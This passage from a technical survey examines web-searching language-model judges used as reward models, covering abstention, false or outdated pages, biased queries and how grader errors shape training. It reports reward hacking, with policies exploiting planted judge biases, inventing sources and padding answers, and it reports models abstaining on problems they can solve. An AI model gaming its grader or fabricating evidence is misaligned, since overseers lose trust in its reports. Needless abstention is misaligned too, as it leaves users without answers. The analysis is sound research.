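Neither rule can separate true claims from false ones when the search finds no conclusive evidence. The default verdict only determines which kinds of claim the policy learns to make.

Finding no evidence is more informative for some claims than for others. Suppose an answer says that the photographer Leonard had no studio in Chicago. Leonard is well known, so if there had been a Chicago studio, a page mentioning it would probably exist, and that single page would refute the claim. Hardly any page lists the cities where someone had no studio, so a search rarely finds explicit support for a negative claim, even a true one. The rule "accept unless contradicted" therefore suits negative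 claims about well-documented subjects.

If a search finds no support for a claim that Leonard won a Nobel Prize, the claim is probably false. Suppose a search would find support for 95% of true claims of this kind and for 2% of false ones. Finding no support then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 5%. *LLMpedia*'s rule would label the claim undecided, which correctly describes the evidence but is a poor guide to the reward. A good default depends on whether a page would probably exist if the claim were true, or if it were false.

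### The causes of SAGE's errors

Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases from AmbigQA and HotpotQA in which SAGE disagreed with the majority of human annotators.

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32% | The evidence was accurate, but the judge misinterpreted it or drew a wrong conclusion. |
| Misread question | 23% | The judge misunderstood the question and wrote unsuitable queries. |
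| Incomplete evidence | 15% | The results lacked the fact needed to check the answer. |
| Hallucination | 13% | The evidence was unclear, and the judge fell back on memory and invented a reason. |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% | Sources disagreed, and the judge failed to weigh them properly. |

These shares add up to 90%, and the paper doesn't account for the other 10%. More than half of the errors came from misreading the question or misusing good evidence, so better search results alone would not have prevented them. In one case, the question was when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment. SAGE found the right year, 1978, but after a second search it accepted 2022, the year the redeveloped hospital opened.

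In another 35% of cases the evidence was missing, unclear or contradictory, and an "undecided" verdict would have given the judge a better option. SAGE's final prompt instructs the judge to return "False" unless the evidence or its own knowledge supports the answer. The judge can therefore still accept an answer without supporting evidence, based on recall that may be wrong.

The paper's categories are rough. Its example of hallucination is a question about which star of the television series "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". The answer names Sarah Michelle Gellar, the search finds Laurie Metcalf, and SAGE rejects the answer. The paper lists this as a false reject, although the verdict looks correct and based on clear evidence.

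### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

An "undecided" verdict is useful only if the judge can tell when to use it. Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the evidence was sufficient in 115 difficult examples, and it was right on 93%. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had to answer questions from insufficient evidence, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The strongest models were still right 35% to 62% of the time, so always abstaining in these cases would lose many correct answers. These are 2024 models, and the abstention results come from answering questions rather than judging answers.

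Pavlíček and colleagues tested a recent judge on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The table shows how many of these claims the judge labelled correctly when searching the small collections and when searching all of Wikipedia. FEVER 2.0 is a later set of claims written to be difficult for fact-checking systems.

| Claims labelled "not enough information" | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
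|---|---|---|
| FEVER (34 claims) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0 (31 claims) | 25 | 8 |

In 48 of the 51 errors with all of Wikipedia, the judge decided that the evidence supported or refuted the claim. Its accuracy on the other Wikipedia claims hardly changed. The results with the small collections suggest that the judge made these 48 errors because it often couldn't tell when relevant passages left a claim open. For 39 of the 65 claims, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, and the judge got 38 right. For the other 26, it contained passages about a related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong. Some of the 48 verdicts may have been justified, because Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

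Training can cause the same weakness. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to check scientific claims, changing only the examples of insufficient evidence. They then tested it on 54 claims paired with related but insufficient passages, which two annotators had checked.

| Insufficient evidence in the training examples | Share of the 54 recognised |
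|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 96% |
| A marker saying that there was no evidence | 1% |
| Related but incomplete passages | 90% |
| A mixture of five kinds | 86% |

The model trained on empty evidence had learned to recognise when the evidence field was empty. The model without fine-tuning scored high partly because it overused the verdict "not enough information", choosing it for 45% of all test claims when it was the correct verdict for only 34.5%. Training on the mixture corrected this overuse and made the model better at identifying refuted claims. In a separate test on multi-step claims with one required fact removed, a model trained on empty evidence never correctly chose "not enough information".

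This matters for judges such as Themis, whose developers prepared it for failed tools by blanking out some observations. A blank result is the easiest kind of missing evidence to recognise, so a judge also needs training examples like the one about Donnie Yen, where the search found the film but not the tournament.

Judges also make the opposite mistake, declining to decide when they have all the evidence. In the main experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge did this on 15 claims, even though the researchers had confirmed that its evidence was complete. For instance, it did not accept that describing "Conquest of the Planet of the Apes" as a science-fiction film refuted the claim that it was a horror film. The researchers also gave ten models the same passages for 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the models judged between 8% and 38% of these claims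 "not enough information". However, they hadn't checked whether those passages were complete.

Automatic safeguards can make this worse. The same system replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the judge's reply didn't meet certain conditions, such as citing a passage the judge had marked as supporting the verdict. In the main experiment, this changed 24 verdicts, correcting five mistakes but overturning ten verdicts that had been right.

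Overall accuracy can hide how poorly systems handle undecided or conflicting claims. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on these claims. In their own sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, always answering "refuted" would have been right 66% of the time. That baseline makes the 70.3% accuracy of Yang and colleagues' judge less impressive, although it was measured on a different sample.

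A more expensive judge doesn't make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faulty and on sound claims, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its passages did not say. Given only the answer, the judge flagged no error in three attempts. Given the passages as well, it identified one that listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

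### Letting the judge abstain

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues let the judge decline to give a verdict. The procedure has three steps.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web with the question and the judge gives a new verdict. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, this verdict stands.
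3. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the verdict:

U = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the token "True". U is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.06 when p is 99%. The judge states its decision before explaining it, so p can still reflect doubt.

To set the thresholds, the researchers use 1,000 answers that they already know to be right or wrong. A program tries every pair of thresholds and picks the pair that lets the most verdicts stand while keeping the error rate under a chosen cap. It compares the cap with an upper confidence bound rather than the observed error rate. The true rate should exceed this bound at most 5% of the time. If 30 of 200 standing verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 15% and the bound is about 20%. If 3 of 20 are wrong, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is 34%. Even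 with no mistakes, at least 59 verdicts would have to stand to satisfy a cap of 5%.

The table shows coverage, which is the share of answers that receive a verdict, with Qwen3-8B judging its own answers.

| Method and error cap | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, 20% | 59% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| With search, 20% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| With search, 15% | 91% | 24% | 100% | 49% |
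| With search, 10% | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| With search, 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the judge's error rate is capped at 20%, search greatly increases coverage, the share of answers on which the judge gives a verdict. This is partly because the judge was right 84% of the time on TriviaQA and 88% on PopQA when it searched, so it could meet the cap on those datasets without abstaining. With a 5% cap, coverage was near zero in most of the 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, and never above 21%.

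A better measure of uncertainty would allow more verdicts. When the researchers trained a small add-on to predict whether the judge was right, coverage rose from 4% to 44% on HotpotQA at a 10% cap, and from 0% to 71% on PopQA at a 5% cap.

Search made the judge less certain about 14% of answers on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on Natural Questions and 29% on HotpotQA, typically because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. A higher uncertainty score can be reasonable in these cases, and the second threshold makes the judge abstain in many of them.

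On HotpotQA, at a 20% cap, about three quarters of the gain in coverage came from changing the prompt rather than from evidence. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the search prompt with no results in it. Coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. One possible explanation is that an empty list of results makes the judge more likely to reject answers, and that rejecting is often right on HotpotQA. The paper's text contradicts its table, giving a maximum of 7% for the controls without search.

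### Limits of the error cap

Badshah and colleagues also applied the old thresholds to verdicts from searches they repeated three months later. On both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the error rate stayed under all five caps. Coverage changed by at most 6 percentage points, and on HotpotQA with a 20% cap it fell from 74% to 72%. This is reassuring for widely reported facts, but the test covered one judge and two datasets.

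The guarantee holds only for the model whose answers were used to set the thresholds, which is a bigger difficulty for training. Badshah and colleagues note that changing the answering model, the judge or the task requires new thresholds. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the answering model, pushing it toward answers that the judge rewards. A developer could reset the thresholds at intervals, but each reset would require a new set of answers known to be right or wrong.

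The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the confidence bound is valid for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the program picks the best of many pairs using the same data. With the error rate capped at 20%, a strict correction for this reduces coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The researchers argue that the correction is too severe, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers, and that the coverage they could properly guarantee lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures. In their tests, the uncorrected method kept the average error rate under the cap.

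The labels came from a language model, so the cap limits disagreement with that model rather than actual error. In a run with Qwen3-14B as the judge, replacing those labels with ones based on exact word matching cut coverage on Natural Questions from 81% to 11% at the same cap.

Finally, the cap applies to false accepts and false rejects combined. Suppose that 1,000 verdicts stand and 200 of them are wrong. The error rate is 20%, which meets the cap. But if 300 of the verdicts are accepts, and all 200 errors are among them, two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong.

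### The reward for an undecided answer

When the judge abstains on an answer, Badshah and colleagues set that answer aside for people to review. A training run needs either a reward for such answers or a rule for leaving them out. Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the judge finds one supported and one contradicted but can't decide on the other two. The table gives the advantages under GRPO for four ways of handling the undecided answers.

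| Reward for an undecided answer | Supported | Contradicted | Each undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| None (left out of the group) | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |

When retrieval finds no evidence for or against an answer, the reward model can give it a reward of 0, which rejects any answer that isn't supported, or 1, which accepts any answer that isn't contradicted. A reward of 1 reinforces an invention that nobody can check as much as a well-supported fact.

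On hard questions, giving an undecided answer a reward of 0.5 can reinforce it as strongly as a correct answer. If the judge marks three answers as contradicted and the fourth as undecided, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The undecided answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between half a point and a full point. Leaving the undecided answer out avoids this, since the other three all have a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

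Leaving undecided answers out of the update can still make them more likely, because lowering the probability of contradicted answers raises the probability of others, including ones the judge can't check. A developer who leaves them out should track whether their share grows during training.

The reward for undecided answers should be lower than the reward for abstaining. Reflection gives 0.5 when the policy answers that it doesn't know. If an unverifiable guess also earned 0.5, training would not favor abstaining over guessing. Abstentions need checking too, as the answer about the cost of a second floor shows.

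A harsh penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain even on problems it can solve. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Below a critical value of λ, the model kept answering. At four times that value, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

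False rejects would make a policy more likely to abstain. If a policy is right with probability p, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining as long as the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is below p / (1 − p). For a policy that is right 70% of the time, this limit is 2.3. If the judge wrongly rejects a third of its right answers because they are obscure, the policy appears to be right only 47% of the time. The limit then falls to about 0.9, so a penalty of 1 would make abstaining the better choice.

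The same arithmetic applies to training the judge. *VeriCUA* gives its lowest reward when the judge ends without a verdict, which teaches the judge to decide even when it has little evidence. A developer who wants the judge to abstain could give it 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.8 for abstaining. A verdict would then have a higher expected reward than abstaining only if its chance of being right were above 80%. Unlike calibrated thresholds, this sets no limit on the actual error rate, and the judge might learn to abstain every time.

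## False sources and badly aimed queries

A judge can retrieve a passage that seems to settle the question and still reach the wrong verdict. The page may be false or out of date, the query may have favoured pages that agree with the answer, or the judge may trust what it reads too much or too little. Researchers have mostly measured these errors in models that search to answer questions. A judge writes queries and reads results in much the same way, so it probably has the same weaknesses, though its error rates could differ.

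### Pages that are false or misleading

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total. The models had to search because they couldn't know the invented facts from training. Several independent articles supported each true claim. In one condition, Shah and Ozgur placed a single false article at the top of the first search's results.

| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, false article first |
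|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models could search without limit, but GPT-5 made barely more tool calls with the false article (6.61 on average) than without it (6.45). The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, although the human sample was small.

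The order of search results still affects newer models' answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a results page with one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and swapped their positions. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer by 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the correct document, but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of the trials where it did. The models had only three tool calls each, which gave them little opportunity to check.

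Accurate pages can also mislead. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added correct documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. An accurate page about a studio Herman Leonard opened elsewhere could similarly mislead a judge checking an answer about his Greenwich Village studio.

A false passage can do more damage than a missing one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 80% of false English claims when it had good evidence. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences lowered this to 56%, and altering details in the same share of them lowered it to 22%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and its instructions partly required it to follow the altered text. A judge can detect a well-placed alteration only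 if it has another source or remembers the fact.

### Pages that were once right

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about California's minimum wage. A plain search finds a 2021 article that gives $14 an hour, while a search limited to the past year finds a government page that gives $16. The example dates that page to 2025, but the rate had risen to $16.50 that January, so the second figure is also out of date.

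If a fact changes after pages are stored, a judge that relies on those pages will make the same error repeatedly. In 2025, SAGE correctly found that EMNLP, a conference on language processing, was in Suzhou, China, that year. The 2026 conference is in Hungary. If a developer saved the 2025 pages and used them in 2026 to grade answers to "Where is EMNLP this year?", the judge would pass every answer naming Suzhou and fail every correct one. The stored collection that Chen, Asai and colleagues use has this weakness, though it also makes grading faster and more consistent. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its searches about three months apart, but this offers little reassurance because it used TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions, whose answers seldom change.

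Live search is still much better than memory for facts that change. Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE on FreshQA, questions about recent or changing facts, and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4 grading against reference answers. Search raised agreement by 6 to 28 percentage points in all nine combinations of judge and answering model. For stored pages, a developer can avoid some errors by putting a date in the question, as in "Where was EMNLP held in 2025?"

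### Queries that repeat the answer

SAGE writes its first query from the question alone so that the query doesn't depend on the answer being correct. The BM25 formula shows why this matters. A query word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its IDF weight to the score. Suppose the weights are 6 for "Leonard", 3 for "studio", 2 for "opened" and 4 for "1950". The table compares two made-up passages.

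| Passage | Score for "Leonard opened studio" | Score for "Leonard opened studio 1950" |
|---|---|---|
| Leonard opened his studio in 1948. | 11 | 11 |
| In 1950, Leonard photographed a singer in the studio. | 9 | 13 |

Adding the answer's year to the query moves the second passage to the top, although that passage doesn't say when the studio opened. A page that wrongly dated the opening to 1950 would tie with the first passage on the neutral query but beat it by four points on the query that includes the year.

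SAGE shields only its first query from the answer being checked. Each later query draws on a reflection written by a model that has read the answer. This led to SAGE's error about the Royal Liverpool Hospital. The first search found the right year, but the second query, "Royal Liverpool Hospital redevelopment opening date 2022", repeated the year in the answer, and the results described the redeveloped hospital. Badshah and colleagues examined 299 queries from SAGE's errors and rated only 6% to 8% in each round as off-topic, but a query can be on topic and still be biased towards the answer.

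Xiao and Yu measured this effect in a setting similar to a judge's. They asked models a question either alone or with a wrong answer, worded as a belief the user wanted checked. The table shows how much two results fell when the wrong answer was present.

| Model | Fall in searches finding contrary evidence (points) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.0 |
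| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | None detected |

The GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the evidence against the suggested answer. Haiku 4.5 found it as often as before but was still more likely to answer wrongly, so better queries wouldn't have helped it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes the same distinction between bias in choosing evidence and bias in interpreting it. The search tool in Xiao and Yu's experiment matched keywords in very small collections, so repeating a name in a query would favour pages containing it even if the model had no preference for the answer. The results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 suggest a capable model can avoid the problem.

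When the query leaves out the answer and the prompt is broad, like the one about Leonard's life and work, the search may miss the answer's specific claims. A judge can compromise by naming the subject and the kind of fact but not the value, as in "When did Herman Leonard open his Greenwich Village studio?" The questions that Yang and colleagues' system writes for each claim can take this form, whereas VeriScore searches for the claim itself.

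Including the disputed value in the query sometimes helps, though. If many people wrongly believe that the studio opened in 1950, a page correcting the mistake will probably mention 1950. Running one query with the value and one without it would find such a page and avoid relying on it alone, but this requires a second search.

### When evidence and memory disagree

Suppose that only two years are possible and that the judge is 90% sure from memory that the studio opened in 1948. It then reads a page that gives 1950, from a source that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

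odds of 1950 = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.44

which is a probability of 31%, so the judge should still prefer 1948. A second, independent page of the same quality would raise the probability of 1950 to 64%, and the judge should then change its mind. If the second page only copies the first, the probability stays at 31%. The right verdict therefore depends on how reliable the judge's memory and the sources are, and on whether the sources are independent.

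Some judges rely too heavily on memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly against the reference. In one example, they changed the reference for a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, so an answer naming Joyce John II should pass. With random replacements of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points across four datasets, while GPT-5's fell by less than 3.

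Rejecting a false reference is a mistake only because the instructions say to follow it. But a judge that does this could also reject a correct page that contradicts its outdated training data. The harm may be limited, since Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on facts that change quickly, probably because models are less confident about them.

Prompting did not reliably reduce the losses. A stricter instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points, but asking it to reason first increased its loss on science questions from 48.7 to 66.2. Training a model to reason worked better. On the same science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o also relied on its memory when acting as a judge, and suggests that stronger models may be worse. That suggestion rests on GPT-5.2's results in a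 different task, and GPT-5's small losses count against it.

GPT-5 can also trust evidence too much. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. For the claims hardest to recognise as false, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with fabricated evidence refined to look credible. Cruder fabrications from an earlier method lowered the rating slightly, to 1.72. GPT-5's close adherence to a reference answer therefore does not show that it can tell when a source deserves trust.

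Sources may also disagree because they describe different times. One of SAGE's test questions was whether the bands Lush and P.O.D. both have four members. The searches returned different counts for Lush, whose line-up had changed over the years. SAGE rejected the answer "yes", which the human annotators had accepted. A better query would have established which line-up the question referred to.

### Defences and their costs

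A developer can restrict the search to trusted collections, as OpenRM does with Wikipedia and arXiv. This keeps out most planted pages but also many true ones. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose its own restrictions, such as a website or a date range. The model rarely used these filters when it was only instructed to, so they rewarded it for using them, and its use rose from 10% to 75% of cases. On six datasets, its accuracy as judged by a language model was 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than that of the best earlier web-search model. The datasets contained ordinary questions rather than planted misinformation, so the benefit against false pages could be larger. A badly chosen filter can also exclude the answer, as in the paper's example of a search for the Eiffel Tower's location that was restricted to Chinese government sites and found nothing.

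Weighting sources by reliability is less drastic. In the studio example, a single page from a source that is right 95% of the time would raise the probability of 1950 to 68% instead of 31%. SAGE has no such weights and can't discount several sources that repeat the same error. Somebody has to estimate the weights, and a credible style is a poor guide, since domain experts judged 89.5% of Wan and colleagues' fabricated evidence to be credible. Their defence uses a second model to look for signs of deceptive intent and warn the judge. It consistently reduced the effect of the fabrications, but it adds another model call and could make the judge discount surprising but true evidence.

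Telling a model to search for evidence against its leading answer has mixed results. In Xiao and Yu's exploratory tests, after a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A developer would need to test the instruction on the judge they plan to use.

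Several rounds of searching help with ordinary web results. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own AmbigQA answers, its kappa with human annotators was 0.65 after one plain search and 0.91 after SAGE's three rounds. On HotpotQA, kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.70. The time per answer rose from about 3 seconds to 26. With Tavily instead of the usual search service, three rounds reached only 0.70 on AmbigQA. These tests planted no false pages. Extra searches also don't prevent errors if the judge combines the results badly. In one of Shah and Ozgur's runs, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls and still put a timeline in the wrong order.

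Showing the judge complete documents may help more than another search. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of ten models. But their documents were typically under 20 words, and real pages would use far more of the judge's context and take more compute to process.

### The same errors in a scalar model

A scalar reward model doesn't read web pages when it grades, so a false page published after its training can't change its scores. But it may have learned the same falsehood from its training text, and it will keep rewarding that falsehood, or an outdated fact, until someone retrains it.

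A scalar reward model's lack of search does not protect it from fabricated evidence inside the answer. Wan and colleagues gave their fabrications to the models directly, and a policy could write similar ones into its answers. The scalar model could not look up an invented quotation or study.

A scalar model's errors are also harder to trace. If it gives a high score to an answer that names Erica Campbell as the singer of the "Half & Half" theme song, the developer can't tell from the score whether the cause is a false page in the training text, a mistaken preference label or the answer's confident style. A searching judge can keep a record of its queries and results. A developer can use this record to find a false page, remove it and grade the affected answers again, although the record doesn't prove what caused the verdict, as OpenRM's judgement about Romania showed.

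## How a grader's errors change the model it trains

During training, a policy keeps shifting towards the answers its grader passes, so its answers come to differ from those in a fixed test set. If the grader wrongly passes a kind of answer that makes up 2% of the test set, its measured accuracy barely falls, but the policy may learn to write that kind of answer all the time. The grader's error rates also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Test-set accuracy is therefore a coarse guide to how a grader will affect the policy. In another study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

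### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 or 0, passes right answers with probability a and passes wrong answers with probability b. A right answer then earns a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the gap between them is

J = a − b

A grader that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gap in pass rates, J, of 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers that pass.

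| Right answers in the group | Difference in advantage, perfect grader | Difference in advantage, grader with J = 0.6 | Signal that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |

The same grader costs the policy more of its signal on hard questions. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what happens over a whole training run. If errors are random, the share of wrong answers p changes at the rate

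dp/dt = −η · J / √(q(1 − q)) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly than with a perfect grader. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. They saw the same reversal at zero when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards.

This result assumes that the policy sometimes gets the answer right and that there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy, because they shrink the reward but not the penalty. If the grader accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, a gap a − b of 0.6 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by 1.67. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and undoes the shrinkage by estimating both error rates. If training doesn't divide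 by the standard deviation of the rewards, replacing each reward r with (r − b) / (a − b) is enough. The method raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. Qwen results on this benchmark also call for caution, since entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones, possibly because the model had seen the questions before.

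### Systematic errors

A grader's error is systematic if it depends on a property of the question or the answer. For example, a grader might usually pass a wrong date when the answer attributes it to an invented exhibition catalogue.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong, no source given | 48% | 27% |
| Wrong, with an invented catalogue | 2% | 95% |

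This grader still passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it would get the same scores on a test set as the grader with random errors. But the answers with the highest expected reward are now wrong. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(expected reward / β). The next table applies this formula.

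| β | Average reward | Right answers | Wrong answers with an invented catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 64% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 14% | 86% |

The reward rises all the way down, while accuracy climbs to 94% and then collapses. Light optimisation mostly removes the ordinary wrong answers, which earn 0.63 less than right ones. The advantage of the invented catalogue is only 0.05, and it takes much stronger optimisation for that to matter. (GRPO rescales rewards, so these values of β are not comparable with the ones used in practice.)

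The pass rate can sometimes reveal the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with these same two rates as an example. Its pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true accuracy, so subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6 gives the accuracy. A pass rate of 94% would imply an accuracy of 107%, which is impossible, so the grader's error rates must have changed. At β = 0.1, however, the formula gives an accuracy of about 100%, which is possible, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

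*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker deliberately broken in various ways. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at about 64%, compared with 86% for a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%, because the models learned to write Python code they couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number. "Certainly" did less damage because a model can open with it and still do the sum properly.

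The number of errors a checker made at the start didn't predict how much it harmed the model. A checker that passed near misses only above the right number, or only below it, did more harm than one that passed them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers. Systematic false rejects were much less harmful than false accepts. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

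With a perfect checker on every tenth step, the stalled runs learned slowly, but preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. These experiments used small models, a single task and artificial faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in language-model judges instead. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

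### Errors in long answers

Suppose a grader checks each claim in an answer and wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, with each error independent of the others. If every claim must pass for the answer to earn the reward, an answer with 20 true claims earns it with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The probability is 90% with 5 claims and 36% with 50. Fewer correct answers are rejected when the errors occur together. If one misleading page caused all the false rejections in an answer, up to 98% of fully correct answers would pass.

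The alternative is to reward the fraction of claims that pass. The table compares the two rules for a grader that also catches 60% of false claims. The last row assumes that the group is split evenly between the two kinds of answer.

| Answer with 20 claims | Reward only if all pass | Reward the fraction that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| One false | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.03 |
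| Difference divided by standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The fraction's signal seems far weaker before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference. The choice matters more because it changes which behavior the policy is rewarded for.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim with a 90% chance of passing cuts the expected reward by a tenth, so the policy gains by saying less. Once an answer contains a claim that is almost certain to fail, further false claims barely lower the expected reward. Under the fractional rule, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of passing is above the answer's current average, which encourages padding. If 18 of 20 claims pass, adding 20 safe, true claims raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 and leaves both errors in place. This rule also penalizes a wrong central fact no more than a wrong detail.

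*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rules in a grader for questions about images, with each criterion marked as essential or additional. An answer earns nothing if it fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise it earns a weighted sum. For an account of Herman Leonard's life, the date of the studio might be essential and the names of friends additional. Someone would have to make that distinction for claims that can't be predicted, and Yu and colleagues did not try the method on long factual answers.

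### Over-optimisation of scalar reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a scalar reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

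R = d (A − B · log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

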